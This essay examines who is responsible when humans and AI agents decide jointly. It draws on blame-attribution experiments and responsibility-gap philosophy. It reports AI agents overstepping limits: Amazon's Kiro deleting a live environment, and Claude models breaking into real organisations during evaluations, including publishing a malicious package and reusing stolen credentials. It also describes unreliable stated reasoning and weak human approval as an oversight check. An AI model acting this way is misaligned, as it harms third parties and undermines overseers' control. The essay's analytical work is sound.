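When an agent waits for a person's answer, the action never happens without their approval. A stricter test of whether the person decided is whether they would have refused a bad request. By this test, most of Anthropic's testers did not decide on the dangerous command. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests, presumably some by decision and some by reflex, and the approval rate alone can't show how many of each.

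Many people give the agent permission in advance instead of approving each action. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and that almost half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without asking. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any code. An engineer who sets such a rule has decided to let the agent run commands, but hasn't decided whether it should delete a particular table. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so software that turns them into a permanent rule may grant more permission than the person intended.

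### The Amazon outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 *Financial Times* report on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, who did not need the second person's approval that Amazon normally requires.

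Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. In its public rebuttal, Amazon added that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It also said the event was very limited and affected only a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region.

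The two sides agree on much of what happened, but they rely on different counterfactuals:

| What changes | What stays the same | Likely result | Whose case it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer has narrower permissions | Kiro tries to delete the environment | No outage | Amazon's |
| A person or an ordinary tool does the work | The permissions are too broad | An outage is possible | Amazon's |
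| Kiro picks a smaller repair, or an engineer stops the deletion | The permissions are too broad | No outage | The newspaper's sources' |

The first and third rows can both be true. If they are, the permissions and the agent's choice each pass the but-for test, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Amazon's evidence therefore supports its claim that the cause was "user error" but not its claim that it was "not AI error".

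The second row is meant to close that gap, but it shows only that an outage *could* have happened without the agent. If an engineer with these permissions would delete a live environment in one repair out of 10,000, and an agent would do so in one out of 100, the same accident could happen with either but would be 100 times as likely with the agent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but outsiders would need the error rates to check the claim.

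After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, evidently because it thought a colleague might catch such an error. If a colleague could have caught this one, whoever let engineers work without peer review also contributed to the outage. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the engineer saw and approved the deletion beforehand. One senior employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent fix the problem without intervening, and called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

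Both sides' evidence has weaknesses. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and Amazon sells Kiro and had set a target for its own staff to use it. Amazon also called the claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon. That dispute is about which division had the problem, and it does not settle what part the AI played.

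People who work alone have less reason to argue about who is to blame. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident, in which a setup mistake on an engineer's new laptop led Claude Code to erase a live website and its database. The engineer, Alexey Grigorev, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. As in the Amazon case, the accident required both a person's mistake and an agent's action. Grigorev emphasized his decision to remove the checks between them.

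### Naming both causes

Anthropic first took a position close to Amazon's when its own models caused harm. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models' task was to find secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left them with access. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they found was part of the exercise.

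In September, after more analysis and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic changed its assessment. It still held that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. But it now also criticised the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on ("biased reasoning") and for pursuing the task even when this could do harm ("recklessness").

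The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic changed its mind partly because it could rerun the models from chosen points, with edited evidence, and see whether they behaved differently:

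| Model | What happened in the incident | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Wrote that it was in a simulation and attacked | Still attacked when the evidence of a real internet was clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Realised that its target was real and stopped | Kept attacking in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked | Attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised it |

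In the first two rows, the original record was misleading. Mythos 5 appeared to have made an honest mistake, but correcting the supposed mistake barely changed its behavior. The research model appeared to have behaved well in the end, but this may have been luck. Anthropic acknowledged that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said it believed.

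What happened required both the misconfiguration and the models' conduct, just as what happened at Amazon probably required both the permissions and the agent's choice. Naming both causes is more useful than naming one, because each needs a different remedy. Isolating the tests would not make Mythos 5 less reckless elsewhere, and retraining it would not close the connection to the internet. Anthropic was judging its own models and procedures, so it had an interest in the outcome too. It has given METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, wide access to investigate.

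In these incidents, nobody approved the model's individual steps or intervened between them during runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. People made their decisions beforehand, when they built the tests, wrote instructions that set no limits on where the model could search, and ran the models without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Counting only the decisions made during the runs would have assigned almost all of them to the model and missed the earlier human decisions that left it connected to the internet.

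### What an investigator would need

Six kinds of record would help to establish who decided what:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether the person asked for the harmful action, forbade it or left it open |
| Options shown | Which alternatives and warnings the person could see |
| Permissions | What the agent could do without asking, and who had allowed it |
| Time spent | Whether the person had time to read the request |
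| Edits | What the person changed before and after approving |
| Model version | Which system to rerun, and with which settings |

In the Amazon case, the record of the options presented would show whether Kiro had requested permission to delete the environment and how it had worded the request. The permissions record would show who had given the engineer such broad access. Investigators need both the request as the person saw it and the command that ran, because the two can differ. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites recent work on this problem, known as "approval laundering".

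Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. Most software projects keep a history of changes in a system called Git. Crosley explains that Git records who made each change, when, in which files, what changed, and a short message. That often works for code written by people, who can explain in the message why they made the change. When an agent writes the code, the instructions, alternatives and reasons are in the session, and a one-line message leaves out nearly all of them.

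The most common way to mark AI-written code is with a line in the commit message that names the AI as a co-author. According to a thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, GitHub's Copilot adds this line by default, but users can switch it off, and some Claude Code users switch off its version. A missing line therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the code. The line also covers the commit's whole set of changes, so it can be the same whether the agent fixed a spelling mistake or wrote everything.

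A mark on the code also can't show the influence of an agent's advice. Amazon's retail website had several serious failures in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Amazon's position that none of them involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A perfect system for marking AI-written code would have attributed that change entirely to the engineer. According to the *Financial Times*, an internal document had originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the failures. Investigators would therefore want earlier drafts of a company's account as well as its technical logs.

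Labelling code as AI-written may not make people much more careful when they review it. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code with this label but did not review it more thoroughly overall. They also cite evidence that changes with an AI co-author got fewer recorded comments and reviews than changes by people alone, and that developers accepted them faster. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, so the label may not be the reason.

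Full session logs contain much more, but they are hard to use. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 coding-agent sessions containing 20,577 actions with software tools, about 457 per session and nine for each exchange that a person started. More than 40% of the sessions lasted over 24 hours. In 16 of the 45, the logs contained text that looked like passwords or other credentials, so keeping full logs also creates a security risk. *Atlas* (2026) interviewed 12 people who used coding agents for research, some in runs of over 19 hours, and found that even these users, who had set the tasks themselves, had difficulty working out how the agent's outputs advanced their goals.

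Even a complete log would not show what the person was thinking. An engineer who approves a request after two seconds may have recognised a command they had checked many times before, or may have clicked without reading. A long delay is also ambiguous, since the engineer may have been studying the command or away from their desk. The Mythos 5 incident showed that an agent's written reasoning is also not a reliable guide to why it acted.

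An organisation could check beforehand how carefully its engineers review permission requests by occasionally replacing one with a request that looks dangerous but does nothing, as Anthropic did with its testers. If an engineer had refused 18 of 20 such requests, the organisation could reasonably treat their approvals as decisions. If they had refused only two, their approval of a harmful command would be weak evidence that they had considered it. The results would have to come from the same kind of work as the approval being judged, and from a similar point in the session, since people who catch a dangerous command in the first ten minutes may well miss it after 50 requests.

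## Whom do people blame when a joint decision goes wrong?

Most people who hear about an accident know only a brief account of it. Psychologists study how people assign blame from such accounts by asking them to read short scenarios, called vignettes, and rate each party. In some of these experiments people blame the human more, in some they blame the machine more, and in others the blame doesn't depend on which party is the human and which is the machine.

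### One mistake or two

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver monitors and can intervene. Either can be a human or a machine. The car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways:

- **Bad intervention:** the primary driver is on a safe course, and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian.
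- **Missed intervention:** the primary driver heads for the pedestrian, and the secondary driver fails to swerve away.

In the first study, 786 Americans rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales. After a bad intervention, they rated the driver who made the mistake about 64 points higher than the one who did not, and whether the mistake was made by a human or a machine made no reliable difference. After a missed intervention, where both drivers made a mistake, they rated humans about 17 points higher than machines.

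The gap arose largely because people were more lenient towards machines that shared control with a human. When machines held both roles, their average score was 68. A machine that did the same thing scored 57 if a human was monitoring it and 53 if it was monitoring a human.

The gap appeared in all five studies, but its size varied a great deal:

| Scenario where both drivers erred | Participants | Extra points for the human |
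|---|---|---|
| Short description | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short description | 382 | 17.5 |
| Dilemma between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Realistic newspaper article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last study repeated the previous one with a sample that matched the American population, and the gap shrank by three-quarters. The smaller gap probably reflects public opinion more accurately.

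Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such gap. Their three studies, with 628 participants, covered driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the first two, people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines alike. In the third, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, again regardless of which was human. However, with about 200 people per study, a difference as small as 2.6 points could easily have gone undetected.

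### Who chose the harmful act

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much each party decided. In their scenarios, one party gives an instruction and the other steals money by hacking into bank accounts. The instructor either orders the hacking or asks only for money, leaving the other party to choose the method. About 160 people read versions in which a human instructed an AI, and another 160 read versions with the roles swapped. They rated how far each party caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100:

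| | Human instructs, AI hacks | AI instructs, human hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor orders the hacking | Human 82, AI 62 | Human 84, AI 56 |
| Instructor asks only for money | Human 51, AI 80 | Human 93, AI 27 |

When the instructor asked only for money, participants gave the higher rating to the party that chose to hack, whether human or AI. When the instructor ordered the hacking, they gave the higher rating to the human, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to people's belief that an AI has little freedom to disobey an order, whereas a human could refuse.

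One result fits this explanation less well. In a further version, the AI chose the goal as well as the method. This gave it far more autonomy, but its rating stayed about the same (78 compared with 80).

The ratings also depart from the but-for test. When a human ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as likely without the human as without the AI. They still rated the human 20 points higher than the AI as a cause and 39 points higher for blame.

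Causal ratings, like Shapley shares, depend on who counts as a party. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The causal rating of a user who had asked only for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different and participants could rate every party as highly as they liked. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's rating, but hardly changed the AI's. The groups being compared were recruited separately, and the later participants were about eight years older on average, so some of the differences may come from the samples.

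### An AI partner compared with a human one

In many real failures, nobody knows which member of the team made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied this situation in four experiments with 1,801 participants. A two-member team at a lender assesses loan applications, and an internal audit finds the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants. One member is always human, and the other is either an AI or a second human. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being the human, and in others they judged somebody else:

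| Study | Whom participants judged | Human's share with an AI | Human's share with another human | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

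The effect size d, like Hedges' g, is measured in standard deviations. The human's share was about 10 points higher with an AI partner, and the severity of the harm made no significant difference.

People did not always hold the human more responsible than the AI. In the first study, participants who imagined working with an AI gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility, though this was still more than participants who imagined working with a human colleague gave themselves. Participants divided responsibility using a slider, so they could not hold both parties fully responsible or blame the bank for how it had set up the team.

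Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, and therefore treat the human as the one with real discretion. In the second study, participants also rated the relative autonomy of the two team members. The human scored about 71 out of 100 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with another human. Statistically, this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point effect on responsibility.

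That is only moderate support for their account, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answers, and more than half of the effect remains unexplained. The researchers also found evidence against two alternative explanations. Participants did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth when working with an AI. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility. Joo had proposed that seeing a humanlike mind in an AI increases blame for the AI and reduces blame for the humans involved, and according to Carro and Lagnado, Joo's experiments supported this. Joo used scenarios inspired by real wrongdoing, whereas the lending scenarios left open who had done wrong.

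The fourth study randomly assigned people either to imagine themselves in the role or to judge an employee called Jo. Those imagining themselves took 8 to 10 points less responsibility than others gave Jo. Having an AI partner instead of a human one raised the human's share by about the same amount in both groups. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so people who imagined working with an AI took about as much responsibility as others gave Jo when Jo worked with a human. Participants had nothing at stake, however, and may have been more willing to accept responsibility than an employee whose job was at risk. Their answers are also not evidence of how responsible people feel after actually doing a task with a machine, as participants did in Douer and Meyer's experiments.

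Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer because the scenario gave no reason to blame either member. But if AI systems cannot be morally responsible, as Porter and colleagues argue, participants who were thinking of moral responsibility had good reason to blame the human more. That would still be unfair to a loan officer who could not have caught the error. Cases like this are behind the argument that operators absorb blame they do not deserve.

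### When the AI only gives a warning

People assign some responsibility to an AI even when it makes no decision. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching that has right of way. An AI assistant, if switched on, warns the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants said how far they agreed that each party was responsible for the outcome, from −100 to 100. Switching the assistant on changed the average ratings as follows:

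| Outcome | Driver's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | −28 | +47 |
| No crash | −43 | +137 |

After a crash, participants held the driver much more responsible than the AI, by 68 points. When the driver avoided a crash, participants credited both about equally. They also described the AI as a tool, although people do not usually hold tools responsible.

In a follow-up with 194 people, the device had no AI. Whether it was on or off changed its rating by 14 points and the driver's by 17, and neither difference was statistically significant in the researchers' model. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility is shared only when AI is involved. The evidence for this is stronger for the assistant's rating, which changed by 47 points with AI and 14 without, than for the driver's, which changed by 28 with AI and 17 without.

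### Simulating what would have happened

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tried to predict people's judgments from counterfactuals. In their simulated commutes, a human and an AI share a car that must cross a grid of streets before time runs out. The human knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where traffic is congested, and neither knows about accidents. At a random moment, the AI asks who should drive the rest of the way, and the human decides.

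The model focuses on that decision. It replays the commute many times with the opposite choice and calculates:

```
human's responsibility = a + (b × E) + (c × S) + (d × E × S)

E = probability that the human would have made the other choice,
    given what they knew
S = probability that the other choice would have got them there on time
```

The researchers estimate the weights a to d from participants' ratings. E depends on the human's beliefs, while S depends on the actual roads and traffic. If the human takes the wheel despite having good reason to think the AI would do better, and the AI's route was in fact clear, E and S are both high. If the AI's route was blocked, S is low, but E is still high because the human's reasoning was just as poor.

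To determine the AI's responsibility, the model calculates whether the car would have arrived on time without the AI's help. It also assumes that the AI is more responsible when the human is less responsible.

Fifty people watched 16 commutes, all of which ended in failure, and rated both parties from 0 to 100. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared their model with a simpler one based only on how long each party had been driving. The figures are correlations with the average rating for each commute:

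| Ratings of | Counterfactual model | Time spent driving |
|---|---|---|
| The human | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| The AI | 0.64 | 0.96 |

People therefore seemed to judge the human partly by what a different choice would have achieved, and the AI mostly by how much it had done. But ratings of the AI differed little between commutes, so there was less variation for either model to explain.

A more direct test gave weaker evidence that counterfactuals matter. It used pairs of commutes that looked identical except for one traffic spot, which determined the outcome of the other choice. Participants rated the human 6.5 points more responsible when the other choice would have succeeded, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 13.8. The full counterfactual model predicted the group's ratings best overall, but individuals differed a good deal. Among the six versions the researchers compared, it was the best fit for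 only three of the 50 participants, while time spent driving was the best fit for 21.

### When the result comes late

Vignettes describe what each party did, but members of a real team may have to infer it from a result that arrives long after their decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval strategy game. Players had five aircraft and up to seven minutes to protect their own carrier and attack the enemy's. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack. Players saw a final score at the end of the game. The analysis covered 26 people, who each played six games.

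The timing of the defence affected the score most. Sending aircraft late and gradually tended to score best, but the defence adviser favoured sending them early and together. After a bad game, many players kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attacks, which had less effect on the score. After a good game, they were more likely to keep the timing of their attacks the same. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser.

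The evidence for blame is indirect because it comes from changes in play. After each game, players said whether either adviser had given a completely wrong suggestion, but their answers were not analysed. A player who holds aircraft back after a defeat may simply be more cautious, without blaming the attack adviser. The experiment also had no version with immediate feedback, so it cannot show that the delay in feedback caused the mistake.

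### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The vignette experiments differ in what each party did and in how much it could choose:

| Situation | Whom people held more responsible |
|---|---|
| Only one driver makes a mistake (Awad and colleagues) | The driver who made it, human or machine |
| Both drivers make a mistake (Awad and colleagues) | The human |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack (Carro and Lagnado) | The AI |
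| Human orders the hacking, AI obeys (Carro and Lagnado) | The human |
| Human and machine act independently (Meier and colleagues) | Whichever broke a norm |
| Team makes a mistake, unclear who (Nyilasy and colleagues) | The human, in most versions |

When only one party has done something wrong, people mostly blame that party. Whether a party is human seems to affect blame more when both have done wrong or when nobody knows who did. This would explain why an AI that chooses to hack gets most of the blame, while an AI on a lending team gets less than a human colleague would.

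Acting last explains much less. When both drivers erred in Awad and colleagues' scenarios, the secondary driver scored between 7 points lower and 2 points higher than the primary driver, depending on the study. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants gave the party that did the hacking the higher causal rating in three of the four combinations, but not when an AI was following a human's order.

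The findings of Awad and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Meier and colleagues. They may differ because a driver who shares control has a duty to monitor the other driver, while independent parties have no such duty. But Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the human more even when the machine was monitoring, so a duty to monitor cannot be the whole explanation.

The questions also differ: Carro and Lagnado's participants could give both parties 100, while on Nyilasy and colleagues' slider, raising the human's score lowered the AI's by the same amount. A 10-point shift on that slider widens the gap between the two parties by 20 points, so the sizes of the effects cannot be compared directly.

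### Juries and official inquiries

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both the driver and the car had erred. They cited two early fatal crashes in which neither the human nor the machine braked in time. After a Tesla driver died in 2016 while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, the US road safety regulator did not find Tesla at fault. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a prosecutor cleared the company of criminal charges. These decisions are weak evidence about blame, because a company can make a serious mistake without committing a crime or selling a defective car.

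A later verdict fits the prediction only in part. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a stop sign in Florida while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone, killing a woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The human driver got the larger share of the blame, as in the vignettes where both drivers erred, but the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla and more than $42 million in compensation. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla denied its technology had played any part and asked for a new trial. The company has since failed to overturn the verdict, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

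Other juries have sided with Tesla, but not necessarily because they were lenient towards machines. In a 2023 trial over another death, the plaintiffs' lawyer said that Autopilot had made the car swerve, while Tesla's lawyer said that someone in the car must have turned the wheel (Fortune, 2023). Participants in a vignette study would have known which of these happened, but the jurors had to decide for themselves, and any who believed Tesla's account could side with the company without excusing a machine error.

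## Can a joint decision leave nobody morally responsible?

People usually find someone to blame for an accident, but that person may not deserve it. Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility include control (the person could have chosen otherwise) and knowledge (the person could have foreseen the consequences). Machine learning makes both conditions harder to meet, and a human-agent team also divides control and knowledge among people who may never speak to one another.

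### Matthias's argument

The debate began in 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could justly be blamed. The argument has six steps:

1. People are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets these conditions. The operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. If you burn down your house with a candle, it is your fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the maker's.
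3. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing its rules. They cannot read what it has learned and can only test how it behaves. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on surroundings they do not control.
4. The operator often cannot supervise the machine either, because it has better information or works too fast.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.
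6. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs, so such harms will become more common.

Matthias accepted that some accidents have always been nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. Matthias worried that learning machines would bring such cases into everyday life.

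The third step is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, such as the lift system in Matthias's example, which adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. It is weaker for a prescribing tool that stops learning before its release, because the makers can test the exact version that hospitals will use. They still cannot predict its output for every patient.

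In another of Matthias's examples, the designers of a lung cancer detector made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They knew that false alarms would happen, so if they are blameless, it is because they made a reasonable trade-off, not because they lacked foresight.

### Adding a reviewer

In a footnote, Matthias considered having an expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismissed the idea because the detector was meant for places without an expert. Matthias thought nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Human-agent teams now routinely include both an expert and a machine. In the clinician case, a person with medical training made the final choice.

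Dividing responsibility between a system's maker and the clinician who uses it may still leave nobody responsible, because each has an excuse. The maker can say that the clinician was free to refuse the recommendation, and the clinician can say that they had no way to check it in the time available.

The maker's excuse succeeds only if the maker had good reason to expect clinicians to catch this kind of error. To have that reason, the maker usually needs to tell clinicians about the tool's weaknesses and give them a way to check its output. It is not enough that clinicians are free to reject the output. Anthropic's testers were free to refuse a dangerous command, and most approved it. A company that had seen this result could not reasonably treat approval as a safeguard.

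The clinician has a valid excuse if relying on the tool was reasonable and the checks a careful clinician would have made could not have revealed the error. The excuse fails if the patient's record listed an allergy to drug A. It also fails if the clinician could easily have learned beforehand that the tool was unreliable for such patients, but never asked.

Assuming that each party could have done better at a reasonable cost, the two excuses combine like this:

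| | Clinician could have caught the error | Clinician could not have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker had good reason to expect clinicians to catch it** | The clinician is to blame | Neither is to blame |
| **Maker had no such reason** | Both are to blame | The maker is to blame |

Both excuses hold when the maker's expectation was reasonable but wrong. Suppose the maker tests the tool with clinicians who have ten minutes per patient, finds that they catch nearly every error, and tells hospitals to allow that much time. A hospital then allows two minutes, and the clinicians have no say. The maker and the clinicians have a good excuse, but the managers who set the shorter limit do not.

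Sometimes nobody else is to blame either. If the injury came from a drug interaction that was unknown at the time, everyone has a good excuse. But this is an ordinary accident, which could also have happened to a clinician working alone.

The case is more troubling when better decisions would have prevented the harm but no single person decided badly. For example, a developer accepts slightly lower accuracy for a rare group of patients, a manager trims a minute from each review, and a clinician trusts a tool that has been right for months. Each decision might be reasonable on its own, but together they injure a patient. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Porter and colleagues think AI makes it worse because so many people influence how a system behaves.

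### Doubts about the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the argument in two cases. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, it is not appropriate to blame anyone, so the demand to blame someone is mistaken and there is still no gap.

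This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that every serious harm must have a culprit, but it is less convincing to patients who object to the arrangement itself. Suppose a hospital's doctors used to make ten careless dosing errors a year, and each injured patient could demand an apology from the doctor. The hospital then installs a tool that leads to ten similar errors a year, for which everyone has a good excuse. Nobody is escaping blame they deserve, but the patients have lost their claim to an apology, and they can reasonably ask the hospital why it chose such a system.

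Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more clearly when these gaps occur and why they would matter. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That may be true of the word "gap", but Königs could use a different word. The hospital example answers him better because it shows what the patients lose.

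Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. An investigator can ask this without first finding a culprit, but if the risk is unacceptable, they still have to work out which of these people should have reduced it.

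*Tragic Choices* argues that a responsibility gap may be welcome when every option wrongs someone, such as when a doctor must choose which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Handing the choice to a machine could spare the doctor the guilt. The argument does not apply to the clinician case if drug B was simply the better drug.

### Responsibility further back

Other replies accept that the person at the screen may have a good excuse, and hold someone else responsible. In 2018, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that robots in human-robot collaborations act under human supervision, somewhat as subordinates act under a superior. On this view, the people who supervise the robots and can change how they work remain responsible for what the robots do.

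In the clinician case, Nyholm's view shifts attention to the vendor and the hospital. The clinician can refuse drug A for one patient but cannot retrain the tool, change its threshold or withdraw it. The vendor and the hospital can do these things. They may be blameless for the first injury caused by a hidden flaw, but it is hard to excuse them for the tenth if they had reports of the first nine.

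Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, repeat an objection to Nyholm from the philosopher Heinrichs and others. If many people contributed to a harm, each contribution may be so small or obscure that punishing any one person seems unjust. This is a serious problem for punishment, but less of one for milder demands, such as asking the person who set the threshold to explain or change it.

Another reply is that someone is to blame for deciding to use the machine at all. Nobody could have foreseen the particular injury, but that person knew the system was unpredictable and used it anyway. According to Vallor and Vierkant, the usual answer is that refusing to use such systems would mean giving up their benefits, including better overall safety.

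An invented example shows what this answer leaves open. Suppose clinicians injure 30 of every 10,000 patients when they work alone and 20 when they use the tool. Five of those 20 would have been safe without it. The hospital could roughly predict the number of such patients, but not who they would be.

If the hospital had no safer option, it was right to use the tool, and it does not deserve blame for the five injuries. But it chose a tool it knew would injure some patients, so on Porter and colleagues' account the injuries are still its doing, and it owes those patients an explanation. If a cheap warning on the screen would have prevented four of the five injuries, whoever decided to leave it out deserves blame for those four.

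It is harder to say what it means for "the hospital" to be responsible. Porter and colleagues treat an organisation's moral agency as reducible to that of its members. On that view, if every member has a good excuse, so does the hospital, and the problem of many hands returns. Philosophers who think organisations are moral agents in their own right can blame the hospital for a bad policy even if no employee is to blame for it.

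Vallor and Vierkant think that most of this debate focuses on the wrong conditions for responsibility. They cite psychological evidence that people often lack full control over their actions and don't know their real reasons for acting, yet we still hold one another responsible. If Matthias's argument required complete knowledge and control, it would excuse nearly everyone, including clinicians who work without computers. A more plausible requirement is *enough* knowledge and control, which somebody in a large organisation will often have.

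They argue instead that the purpose of blame is to make people better at acting responsibly. Blame can do this only for people who are affected by how others react to them. They argue that AI systems are not affected in this way, and that large organisations often shield the people behind the systems from these reactions. In the clinician case, the clinician has to face the injured patient, while the engineer who chose the threshold may never hear about the injury. Blame is then most likely to affect someone who cannot fix the tool.

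### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's speed. Without speed readings, the autopilot handed control to the pilots and switched off protections that normally prevent a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down.

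The design of the aircraft made the mistake harder to correct:

- The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back.
- When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.
- The pilots had little practice in flying by hand, because the autopilot normally did most of the work.

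Airbus already knew about the problem with the tubes and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The official French report described a combination of causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish adds that the certification rules for autopilots encourage this focus, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over.

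Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes. They should have known how to recover from a stall, and they had time to do it. But Elish argues that their mistakes drew attention away from the people who designed the controls, delayed the repairs and planned the training.

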